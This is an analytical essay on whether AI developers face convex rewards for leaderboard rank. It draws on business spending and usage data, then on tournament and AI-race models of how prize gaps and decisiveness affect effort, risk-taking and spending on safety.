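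Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% and Fable 5 for 8.0%. The 8.0% is lower than Ramp's other figure for Fable 5, perhaps because the ten models listed add up to 63% of spending. The table combines the two comparisons, with spending on Fable 5 set to 100.

| Model | Place on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 | Business spending in July 2026 |
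|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | First | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Below first | About 133 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Below first | About 350 |

The first-place model earned less than two lower-ranked models, so the gain from each higher rank does not grow toward the top here. Ramp concludes that Fable 5's extra performance was not worth its price to most businesses.

The data cover three models soon after one of them came out, and businesses take time to switch. Ramp's sample also leans toward technology firms, though Ramp thinks this makes Fable 5 look more popular than it was. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic sells both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Ramp's percentages imply that these businesses spent about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models as on OpenAI's. Having the top-ranked model may have helped Anthropic sell its cheaper ones. If so, part of the reward for first place would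 appear in Opus 4.8's row.

### Who loses when a new model arrives

Demirer and colleagues tested whether new models take usage from rivals, as they would in a tournament, by tracking daily usage on OpenRouter for 20 days before and after several launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as the new model's usage rose, while usage of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet also took usage mainly from its predecessor. Usage of Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a frontier model at launch, grew gradually as demand for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model levelled off, but there was no visible sudden switch.

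The most dramatic launch was Grok Code Fast 1, which xAI marketed as a fast, cheap alternative to existing coding models. xAI made deals with coding apps and subsidised the price, and the model was free on Roo Code, a popular coding app. Within a week it had a huge share of tokens, yet usage of the other leading models stayed on trend. Google's and Anthropic's shares fell because total usage grew. Shares always add up to 100%, so any growing market looks like a tournament if you look only at shares.

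These launches suggest little business stealing happened in the first few weeks. But rivals might have grown faster without the new model, and the comparison assumes nothing else affected usage at the same time. On Azure, the share of firms using the two most popular older models fell steeply after GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but those were probably OpenAI's own models, given what Azure was selling.

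Substitution may also depend on the kind of model. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student paper, estimated demand for 20 groups of models between August 2025 and February 2026. When the price of a closed or open product rose 10%, demand for another product of the same type rose by about 1.3% on average, while demand for a product of the other type rose by less than 0.1%. A closed developer that loses customers is therefore much more likely to lose them to another closed developer than to an open one.

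### Revenue and valuation

Company-wide figures avoid the problem of one developer owning several models. Kharazian reports that 44.8% of businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic in October 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The gap between first and second was 4 percentage points, and the gap between second and third was 34. If payoffs were convex in rank, the first gap would be larger. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the two most capable models in November. But Kharazian's comparison leaves out Google and counts customers, not dollars.

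Anthropic did not grow just by taking OpenAI's customers. It overtook OpenAI on this measure in April 2026, The Decoder reported, with 34.4% of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3%. Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had hardly changed. Many businesses added a second supplier. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that 16% of businesses paid both companies, up from 8% a year earlier, but warned that some of them might be trying both before settling on one.

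The two companies also have similar revenue. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic took in $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, put OpenAI's revenue at $10 billion in the third quarter, with more than half coming from businesses. Anthropic's $10.9 billion is a forecast and the OpenAI figure covers a different quarter, so these figures can't establish which company earned more, but they show that neither had most of the market. Both companies' revenue can also grow at once. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026.

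Valuations look more uneven, partly because investors set them at different times. Your AI Reference (2026) gives $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic after a funding round about two months later, a difference of 13%. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November. That is about twice OpenAI's March valuation, but expectations rose during the eight months between the two figures. SpaceX was worth about $1.95 trillion, including its rocket business as well as SpaceXAI.

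Share prices also move too much for a small reward for rank to be detectable in them. On its first day of trading, Anthropic's value fell by $260 billion in a few hours, from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to $1.75 trillion at the close.

### The value of reaching far more powerful AI first

A valuation also includes whatever investors expect a company to gain if it is first to build far more powerful AI. Suppose the first developer would earn $10 trillion more than the second. Raising the chance of being first by one percentage point would then be worth $100 billion, about two years of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in May 2026. If the difference is that large, being first could be worth more than everything a developer earns from today's models.

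Market prices can't show how large this prize is. A valuation of $1.75 trillion could equally reflect a 17.5% chance of winning $10 trillion with no other profits, or no such prize and many years of ordinary profits from a growing business.

It is also unclear how much a leaderboard place improves a developer's chance of winning the future prize. Leads at the frontier are short, so today's leader may not be ahead when the prize is won. A high rank could still help a developer raise money and hire researchers to improve its next model. But a company could also win with a powerful model it never entered on a leaderboard. The prize would give developers a strong reason to race on capability even if there were no public rankings.

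### Separating rank from capability

Even when a higher-ranked model earns more, its rank may not be the cause. A new flagship model is usually more capable than the last one. Around the time it climbs the rankings, it also gets press coverage, appears in its developer's products and often comes with a different price. Sales data alone can't separate the effects of causes that change together, which economists call an identification problem.

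Claude Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding test. PitchBook (2026), which provides research to investors, nevertheless attributes Anthropic's lasting advantage to Claude Code, a programming tool that customers have built into their own systems. If that's right, Anthropic would keep many of those customers even after losing first place on the test. But a better model also makes Claude Code more useful, so the effects of the test score and the product are hard to separate.

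None of the studies described here isolates the effect of rank. Demirer and colleagues' launch comparisons come closest to an event study, in which researchers look for a sudden change around a known date, but each launch changed capability, price and publicity as well as rank. Lisk includes Arena ratings in the demand estimates but gives each model a single rating, collected at the end of the period. That helps control for quality but can't show how demand changes when a model moves up or down the leaderboard.

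A better test would look for cases where a model's rank changed while the model stayed the same. In the Llama 4 episode, Maverick's listed rank fell from second to around 32nd, but the version developers could download did not change. If the ranking itself attracted users, growth in that version's usage should have slowed after the fall, although bad publicity could also have slowed it.

Near ties, in which chance decides the order, would provide more cases. Researchers could compare usage of models that narrowly won with usage of models that narrowly came second, much as political scientists compare candidates who barely won or lost an election. A jump in usage between the two groups would show that buyers respond to the rank itself. If usage were about the same for both, developers would have little to gain from a higher rank without a better model.

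### The case for convex payoffs and the case against

The best argument for convexity is that a short lead can win customers who stay for a long time. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked how many users kept returning to each model. About 40% of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active five months later, a much higher share than among users who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues propose that when a model is the first to solve a customer's problem, the customer builds its systems around that model and has little reason to switch.

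By Kharazian's count, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If these businesses each choose one main supplier and need the most capable model, a narrow lead at the right moment could be worth billions. The effect would be stronger on long tasks, where small advantages at each step can compound.

This argument has gaps. Early users may stay longer because they were already more committed. Andreessen Horowitz, which co-wrote the study, also invests in AI companies. GPT-4o Mini, one of the clearest examples of a model with loyal early users, was small and cheap, not the best available. The reward may also go to the first model that is good enough for a task, which would make timing very important but would not require ranking first overall.

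The argument against convexity is that most buyers stop paying for improvements once a model is good enough, and cheaper models keep reaching that point. Tunguz found that the best open model scored about 48% as high as the frontier around the end of 2025 and 80% as high in late May 2026. Tunguz expects each new top model to move less of the market than the one before. Some businesses have told Ramp that they now make cheaper models the default for staff. Price competition is also strong. Kharazian reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month.

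The case against convexity is stronger for what developers earn today. In Ramp's data, the large gap is between the second and third companies, and first place adds little over second. A developer just outside the leading group would then have more to gain from catching up than the leader has from staying first. Convexity is more plausible for future payoffs, where a narrow lead might decide who gets trillions of dollars, but nobody can observe those payoffs yet.

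## How prize gaps set effort and risk-taking

Sales data don't establish how much more first place earns than second. The third link in the argument is what developers would do if the difference were large. Economists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly for employees competing for promotion. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) worked out how the gap between prizes affects effort in the simplest case, two entrants and two prizes. Effort here can mean any work or spending that raises expected performance, including a developer's spending on researchers and computing power.

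### Effort in a two-entrant tournament

Suppose developers A and B compete, and each one's output is its effort plus luck:

output = e + ε

Luck (ε) averages zero, and one developer's luck is independent of the other's. The developer with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin. Effort costs C(e), and each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

A wins if e_A + ε_A is greater than e_B + ε_B, or in other words if B's luck exceeds A's by less than e_A − e_B. Let G(x) be the probability that B's luck exceeds A's by less than x, and let g(x) be the rate at which that probability rises at x. A's expected payoff is then

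payoff = W₂ + (W₁ − W₂) × G(e_A − e_B) − C(e_A)

A little more effort raises A's chance of winning at the rate g(e_A − e_B), and each increase in that chance is worth the prize gap times its size. A keeps adding effort until the benefit of a further unit equals its marginal cost, C′:

(W₁ − W₂) × g(e_A − e_B) = C′(e_A)

B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same effort and the difference between them is zero:

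(W₁ − W₂) × g(0) = C′(e)

The prizes affect effort only through the gap between them, so prizes of 110 and 100 produce the same effort as prizes of 10 and 0. The other factor in the formula, g(0), is the tournament's decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning.

If each developer's luck is normally distributed with standard deviation *s*, the difference between two developers' luck has standard deviation *s*√2, and g(0) is 1/(2*s*√π). If effort costs *c*e²/2, its marginal cost is *c*e. Putting these into the formula gives

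e = gap / (2*cs*√π)

With a gap of 10, *s* = 1 and *c* = 1, each developer's effort is about 2.8. Another 0.1 units of effort would raise a developer's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth 0.28, and would cost about the same amount. Each developer's effort costs it about 4 in total. Since their efforts match, each wins half the time, as it would if neither had made any effort.

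Developers make more effort when luck matters less, up to a point. Reducing *s* from 2 to 1 doubles effort from 1.4 to 2.8. By the formula, halving *s* again to 0.5 would double effort to 5.6. But that much effort would reduce each developer's payoff by 15.9, while an even chance of winning the prize gap adds only 5 on average, so each would do better to make no effort. In this example the formula stops working once *s* falls below about 0.9. Lazear and Rosen note that a stable outcome of this kind exists only when chance is a significant factor. The leaderboard game of Chen, Zhang and Hardt, which has no noise, is unstable for a similar reason.

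The variance of luck is a poor guide to its effect on effort. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares two distributions of luck over the same range, one concentrated near zero and the other at the extremes. The second has three times the variance, but both lead to the same effort when there are two or three entrants. Effort depends on how often entrants' luck is nearly equal, because that is when a little more effort changes the winner.

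### When a prize gap causes too much effort

If each unit of output is worth V, effort is efficient when its marginal cost equals V. An employer running a tournament can get that level of effort by setting the prize gap at V/g(0).

Suppose V is 2, with *s* and *c* still equal to 1. The efficient effort is then 2, which takes a gap of about 7.1. A gap of 10 would raise effort to 2.8, but the extra effort would cost more than it produced. Lazear and Rosen assume that employers compete for workers until average pay equals the value of average output. Under that assumption, a gap of 10 would mean prizes of about 10.6 and 0.6, leaving a worker with 1.7 on average after the cost of effort. The efficient gap would mean prizes of about 7.5 and 0.5, leaving the worker with 2. An employer with too wide a gap would therefore lose its workers to a rival offering the efficient one.

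Paying workers 2 for each unit of output would produce the same effort. Lazear and Rosen show that, if workers do not mind risk, pay by rank and pay by output can be equally efficient.

Nobody sets the gap for AI developers. It emerges from customers' choices, investors' expectations and whatever advantage a lead brings later. There is no employer to narrow it when it is too wide. Effort is too high whenever

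gap × g(0) > V

where V is now the value of another unit of effort to the group whose interests are at stake. For developers competing over fixed prizes, V is zero, so any effort is too much from their joint point of view. For society, V includes benefits to users and useful knowledge for other firms, minus any harm. In the original example, the left-hand side is 2.8. If another unit of effort brought society benefits of 4 and no harm, developers would make too little effort. If it also caused 1.5 in expected accident losses, V would be 2.5 and they would make slightly too much.

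A large prize therefore does not by itself show that effort is excessive. If luck mattered ten times as much in the example, developers would put in a tenth of the effort for the same prize gap of 10.

In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) proves that when firms race to make a breakthrough and the winner takes the whole prize, breakthroughs come earlier than they would if a planner chose research plans to maximise the firms' joint payoff. Suppose the breakthrough is worth $100 million and loses 1% of its value with each month of delay. A firm that arrives a month before its rival gains the whole prize, but the firms together gain only about $1 million from having the breakthrough a month sooner. Whitmeyer's comparison leaves out benefits to users beyond the value of the prize, which could justify more speed, and harm to bystanders, which could justify less.

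### Why steeper prizes can reduce effort

With two entrants, widening the gap between prizes raises effort as long as luck matters enough. With three or more, a larger top prize can shrink the other gaps. If the earlier $70 million, $20 million and $10 million prizes were combined into a single $100 million prize, the gap between first and second would double to $100 million, but the gap between second and third would disappear, so a developer with little hope of coming first would have less reason to try.

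*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2001) studies this trade-off in contests where entrants differ in ability and each knows only its own. Luck plays no part, so the entrant that puts in the most effort wins. If each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last, or less, a single prize produces the most effort on average. If costs are convex, so that each extra unit costs more, several prizes may produce more effort.

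In one of Moldovanu and Sela's examples, three entrants compete and the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort. The same effort costs the weakest possible entrant twice as much as the ablest. The best division gives about 63% of the prize money to first place and 37% to second. The table shows effort at three levels of ability, calculated from their formulas with total prize money of 1.

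| Entrant | Cost relative to the ablest | Effort with one prize | Effort with a 63/37 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablest | 1 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Middling | 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weak | 1.8 | 0.21 | 0.39 |

Sharing the prize reduces the most able entrant's effort by a quarter and nearly doubles the weak entrant's. Average effort rises by only about 4%, so sharing mainly changes who makes the effort. Among AI developers, a single large prize could intensify competition between the top two while leading the others to give up.

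Steeper prizes can reduce effort even when all entrants are equally strong. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, find that when identical entrants have convex costs, again without luck, making prizes more unequal always discourages effort, as does adding entrants. A rival could narrowly beat an entrant whose effort was predictable, so entrants choose their effort at random. Competition drives their average effort cost up to the average prize, however the money is divided. More unequal prizes make that cost vary more, and because costs are convex, the same average cost then produces less effort. If effort e costs e²/2, an entrant who incurs a cost of 2 every time exerts an effort of 2. An entrant who incurs no cost half the time and a cost of 4 the other half exerts an average effort of only 1.4.

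AI developers' costs are probably convex too, since each gain in capability tends to require a larger increase in computing power than the last. More unequal prizes could therefore discourage effort, but Baranski and Goel (2024), in *The effect of competition in contests*, find that greater inequality can either encourage or deter effort, depending on how likely entrants are to be efficient.

A large lead also weakens competition in the Lazear-Rosen tournament. If developer A has a head start of 3 units, with the prize gap at 10 and *s* and *c* at 1, A wins 98% of the time. Both developers cut their effort from 2.8 to about 0.3, because extra effort by either is unlikely to change who wins. The leading AI models have been much closer together than this, so discouragement is more likely among developers well behind the frontier.

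*Performance Responses to Competition Across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* (Boudreau, Helfat and colleagues, 2013) provides field evidence from software algorithm contests in which the organisers assigned contestants at random. In a version of the paper that covers 2,775 contestants in 755 contests, most contestants performed worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled performed better. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the added rivals caused the change. The contestants were individual programmers, though, and a company with investors to satisfy might not give up as easily.

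### Heavy-tailed luck and extra rivals

The division of prizes that produces the most effort also depends on how luck is distributed. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) studies tournaments in which equal entrants with convex effort costs compete for shares of a fixed sum. When luck is normally distributed, giving the whole sum to the winner produces the most effort. When luck follows a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier upper tail, the best division is an equal prize for everyone except the entrant in last place.

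When luck has a heavy tail, the luckiest entrant usually finishes so far ahead that a little more effort from anyone else would not change the winner. Entrants lower down are closer together, so a prize gap between lower ranks gives more of them a reason to try.

In one of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples, ten entrants have Pareto luck and the best plan rewards nine of them. Their formula implies that this plan produces five times as much effort as a single prize if costs rise with the square of effort. The tail in that example is so heavy that average luck is infinite. The lognormal distribution is less extreme, but their results imply that sharing the top prize still produces more effort than a single winner's prize once there are enough entrants.

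*The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (Ryvkin and Drugov, 2020) shows that when more developers join, each entrant's effort and the total effort can both rise or fall, depending on how luck is distributed. The table applies the paper's formula to an increase from two entrants to ten, again assuming that costs rise with the square of effort and that there is enough luck for a stable outcome.

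| Shape of luck | Effort per entrant | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (every value in a range equally likely) | No change | 5 times as high |
| Normal | Falls by 45% | 2.7 times as high |
| Pareto, with the heavy tail of the previous example | Falls by 95% | Falls by 73% |

Nobody can yet say which row best describes AI development. Ryvkin and Drugov point out that studies of real tournaments have treated luck as a nuisance and not tried to estimate its distribution. If breakthroughs are rare and very large, as they often are in research, the bottom row may fit better than the normal distribution used in textbook examples. In that case, a new developer joining the race might reduce total effort.

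### Taking risks to gain rank

So far, entrants have chosen only how much effort to make, but in practice they also choose how risky an approach to take. Top-heavy prizes encourage risk because a big success earns much more than a modest one, while a big failure may earn only slightly less than a small one.

Suppose A is certain to finish on 100 points and C on 94. B is on 95 and can choose one of two projects. The safe project adds three points, which leaves B in second place. The risky project has a 25% chance of adding ten points, which would put B first, and a 75% chance of subtracting two points, which would put B third. The table shows B's expected income in millions of dollars under four pay rules.

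| Pay rule | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes of 70, 20 and 10 by rank | 20 | 25 |
| Prizes of 45, 35 and 20 by rank | 35 | 26 |
| $1 million per point, regardless of rank | 98 | 96 |
| $10 million at 98 points, doubling with each further point | 10 | 320 |

The risky project adds one point on average and the safe one adds three, yet B chooses the risky project under the top-heavy prizes. In general, a developer in second place that could move up or down by one rank gains from a gamble with a chance of success *p* if

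*p* × (first prize − second prize) > (1 − *p*) × (second prize − third prize)

The last row of the table shows that income rising steeply enough with a developer's own capability can encourage gambling, just as competition for rank can. Such income would tempt the leader as well. Under the 70/20/10 prizes, the leader, A, has no reason to gamble, because success would leave it in first place and failure could move it down.

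The same condition gives a different answer for the leading AI companies today. Suppose the first three prizes matched the shares of businesses that paid Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in Ramp's October 2026 data. The large gap there was between second and third, so the second-placed company would need an 89% chance of success to justify a gamble that would leave it either first or third. The third-placed company would have much more to gain from a gamble that might lift it into the top two. This would change if a narrow lead later decided who won a prize worth trillions of dollars.

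In these models, risk means a wide range of possible results, not danger to the public. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) gives the example of the Rainhill Trials, a contest a British railway held in 1829 to find the best locomotive design. One entry, *Cycloped*, relied on a horse and was fairly predictable. *Novelty*, a new type of steam locomotive, might have been far more powerful than anything before it or failed badly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent innovations, won. An AI developer could likewise gamble on an untested training method without making an accident more likely. Such gambles can benefit society, since buyers can use the best result and ignore the failures.

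Evenly matched rivals may also take excessive risks. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) adds a choice of risk to the Lazear-Rosen tournament and finds that entrants take too much risk and make little effort. Riskier methods make the result depend more on luck, which lowers g(0) and with it the reward for effort. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the entrant with the most moderate output. That might work inside a company, but customers are unlikely to prefer an AI model with middling performance.

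Kim and colleagues reach a more favourable result for top-heavy prizes. They let entrants add any gamble that leaves expected output unchanged and cannot push it below zero. For a fixed sum of prize money, a single prize then produces the most effort under a wide range of effort costs, including the convex costs for which Fang, Noe and Strack found the opposite. The results differ because entrants who can gamble with output no longer need to vary their effort to make their results unpredictable. Suppose effort e has a cost of e²/2. An entrant that chooses efforts of 0 and 4 equally often has an average cost of 4. An entrant that always makes an effort of 2, then gambles at equal odds on an output of 0 or 4, gets the same spread of results at a cost of 2.

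The findings of Hvide and of Kim and colleagues do not directly conflict, because the two papers ask different questions and allow different kinds of gamble. Hvide asks what happens when entrants can choose their risk, while Kim and colleagues ask which division of prizes works best when they can. Whitmeyer uses a broader model in which each entrant chooses, at a cost, the probability of each possible level of performance. For identical entrants and a particular family of costs, more unequal prizes raise average performance and make it riskier.

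The prediction about risk has held up well in the laboratory. In *Winning ways*, Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to design gambles with a fixed average performance and awarded prizes by rank. When prizes became more top-heavy, volunteers chose gambles with more spread-out results and a small chance of a very high score. Adding contestants without adding prizes had a similar effect. The experiment isolates the effect of prizes on risk, but it can't show how that effect compares with a company's other reasons for caution, such as the need to keep customers and avoid running out of money.

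### Evidence from mutual funds

The best-known real-world test concerns mutual funds, which pool investors' money and usually charge a percentage of what they manage. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) cites Sirri and Tufano (1998) among the researchers who found that flows of new money are convex in a fund's performance ranking, meaning that top-ranked funds attract a great deal of money but poorly ranked funds do not lose money to the same extent. A manager who is behind midway through the year therefore has a reason to gamble, because a success could attract many new investors and a further loss would drive away relatively few.

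Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year increased the volatility of their returns later in the year by more than funds that were ahead. According to an account in strategy+business, the effect was much stronger in the last few years of the period, as the business and financial media paid more attention to relative performance. Competition for rank predicts this difference between losing and winning funds. If managers' income had simply risen steeply with their own fund's return, those in the lead would have had a reason to gamble too.

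Researchers have since disagreed about this pattern, and some have found that leading funds take more risk than trailing ones. Funds' behaviour within a year therefore gives the theory only mixed support.

Fang, Ke and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kim, which found that fund managers' reward, the flow of money into their funds, became less convex between 2000 and 2008 and that funds took less risk over the same period. That fits the theory, but other changes in financial markets during those years could also have made managers more cautious.

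Fund managers can also change their risk within days by trading shares, whereas an AI developer that bets on a new training method may commit months of work and much of its computing power. So even if trailing fund managers gamble, trailing AI developers may find it harder to do so.

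## How a race divides resources between capability and safety

In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, extra effort costs an entrant money. Most models of AI races instead assume that each developer divides limited staff, computing power and time between capability and safety, so putting more into capability leaves less for safety. This trade-off is the fourth link in the leaderboard argument. Because the models assume it, they can show how far a race would push developers toward capability, but they are not evidence that the trade-off exists.

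### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known of these models comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − *s*

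The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, so precautions that make a team lose the race do nothing to prevent a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 minus what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Enmity is 0 when a team does not mind who wins, and 1 when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the difference in payoff between winning and losing when the AI works, so it does not require the teams to hate each other.

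The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of *n* teams lowers its safety level by a small amount *d*. Its chance of winning rises by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *s* × enmity more than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it is now more likely to cause a disaster, by *d*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

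(*d*/μ) × *s* × enmity = *d*/*n*

*s* = μ / (*n* × enmity)

If the result is above 1, teams choose complete safety. When μ and enmity are both 1, two competing teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With four teams, the risk is 75%. A team's carelessness matters only if that team wins. More rivals make each team less likely to win, so each has less reason to be careful.

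A higher μ makes teams safer. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10.

### What teams know about each other

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk, while a strong team expects to win without cutting corners. If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team:

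*s* = lead / enmity

With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If the leader took more care, the second team could gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. The table shows the risk of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
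| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk, but the other two patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes less likely as more teams join. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and enmity are low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

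These results suggest that a leaderboard could affect safety without changing what anyone earns. It could give evenly matched developers a reason to cut precautions by showing them how close they are. A real leaderboard would have a weaker effect than the public information in the model, because it ranks finished AI systems and gives little information about who will build the next one first.

Because enmity is the gap between the prizes for winning and losing, developers could make the race safer by sharing the prize. In the two-team example with a 50% risk, giving the loser a third of the winner's prize would be enough. Both teams would then choose complete safety, and each team's expected payoff would double from 0.25 to 0.5, but they would have to trust each other to share. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses the same model to study commitments by AI firms to donate part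 of any extremely large profits to benefit society. Such donations narrow the gap between winning and losing if the losing firms also value what the donations fund. If firms make the commitment before a clear leader emerges, it can in theory guarantee complete safety and raise every firm's expected payoff.

### Decisiveness

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They study two states racing to develop a dangerous military technology, and a state's chance of winning depends on its lead in score:

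P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

Arena uses the same curve to relate ratings to votes. Here *m* is the race's decisiveness. When *m* is zero, the winner is random. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Decisiveness is the closest formal counterpart to a steep reward for rank, because it determines how much a small lead adds to a developer's expected winnings. Its effect is easiest to see when two rivals know that they are equally capable. Giving up a small amount of safety *d* then raises a state's chance of winning by *md*/4. Setting the benefit equal to the cost, as before, gives

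*s* = 2 / (*m* × enmity)

again with a maximum of 1. Doubling the decisiveness therefore has the same effect as doubling the prize gap, much as in Lazear and Rosen's formula. The table sets enmity at 1.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a 0.1-point lead | Safety level chosen by equal rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |

Rivals usually differ in capability, which complicates the result. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that greater decisiveness always increases any nonzero risk when states know only their own capability, or not even that. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations of that case, the risk rises sharply with decisiveness until *m* reaches about 20, then falls slightly, possibly because the stronger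 state, which can take more care, wins more often.

Decisiveness also determines whether states are safer when they know each other's capabilities. States compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In one simulation, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Below 6, even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. Under private information, a weak state doesn't learn that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks.

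The same leaderboard might therefore make one race safer and another more dangerous. If similar models earn similar amounts, as sales data suggest the top two companies' models do today, publishing their scores might do little harm or even help. Publishing them could be dangerous if a narrow lead decided who got trillions of dollars. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one than when nobody knows which approach will work. AI would be an example of refinement if its progress came mainly from scaling up known methods.

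Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the American and Soviet race to build long-range missiles. By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race, but it does not test the model because it was chosen to illustrate it.

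They also consider races in which either the winner or the loser can cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI today, since several companies release powerful models at about the same time. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows any capabilities. Their formula implies that each state would choose a safety level up to 45% lower than if only the winner's precautions counted, because its precautions would slow it down just as much but do only half as much to prevent a disaster.

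### A worked example

The following example is only an illustration, with formulas chosen for simplicity. Two developers each have a budget of 1. The first spends *x* on speed and 1 − *x* on safety, and the second spends *y* on speed and 1 − *y* on safety. The first developer's chance of winning is *x*^*r*/(*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*), where *r* is the decisiveness of the race. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety share, and the loser gets nothing. With a prize of 1, the first developer's expected payoff is

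payoff = (1 − *x*) × *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

When the two are level, spending 1% more on speed raises a developer's chance of winning by about *r*/2 percent. It also reduces the project's chance of success by about *x*/(1 − *x*) percent. The developer stops shifting money when these are equal:

*r*/2 = *x*/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *r*/(2 + *r*)

With *n* developers, the same reasoning gives *x* = *r*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + *r*(*n* − 1)). The table shows the share of its budget that each developer spends on safety.

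| Number of developers | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 43% | 27% |
| 6 | 55% | 38% | 23% |
| Very many | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Decisiveness affects the safety share more than the number of developers does here. With two developers, raising *r* from 1 to 4 halves the share, while keeping *r* at 1 and adding any number of rivals reduces it by at most a quarter.

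The size of the prize does not appear in the formula, so developers would divide their budgets the same way for $1 billion as for $1 trillion. A larger prize makes winning more valuable but also increases the loss from failing after winning. Lazear and Rosen's entrants do respond to the gap between the winning and losing prizes, because the cost of their effort does not depend on the prize. If moving faster reduces safety, a large prize does not by itself explain why developers would neglect safety.

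The split between capability and safety depends on how the second prize compares with the first. Suppose the loser receives a fraction *b* of the first prize, whether or not the winner's project succeeds. The equilibrium becomes *x* = *r*(1 − *b*)/(2 + *r*). At *r* = 4, prizes of $70 million and $20 million would raise the safety share from 33% to 52%. If the two prizes were proportionally as close as the shares of businesses that paid Anthropic and OpenAI in Ramp's October 2026 data, it would be 94%.

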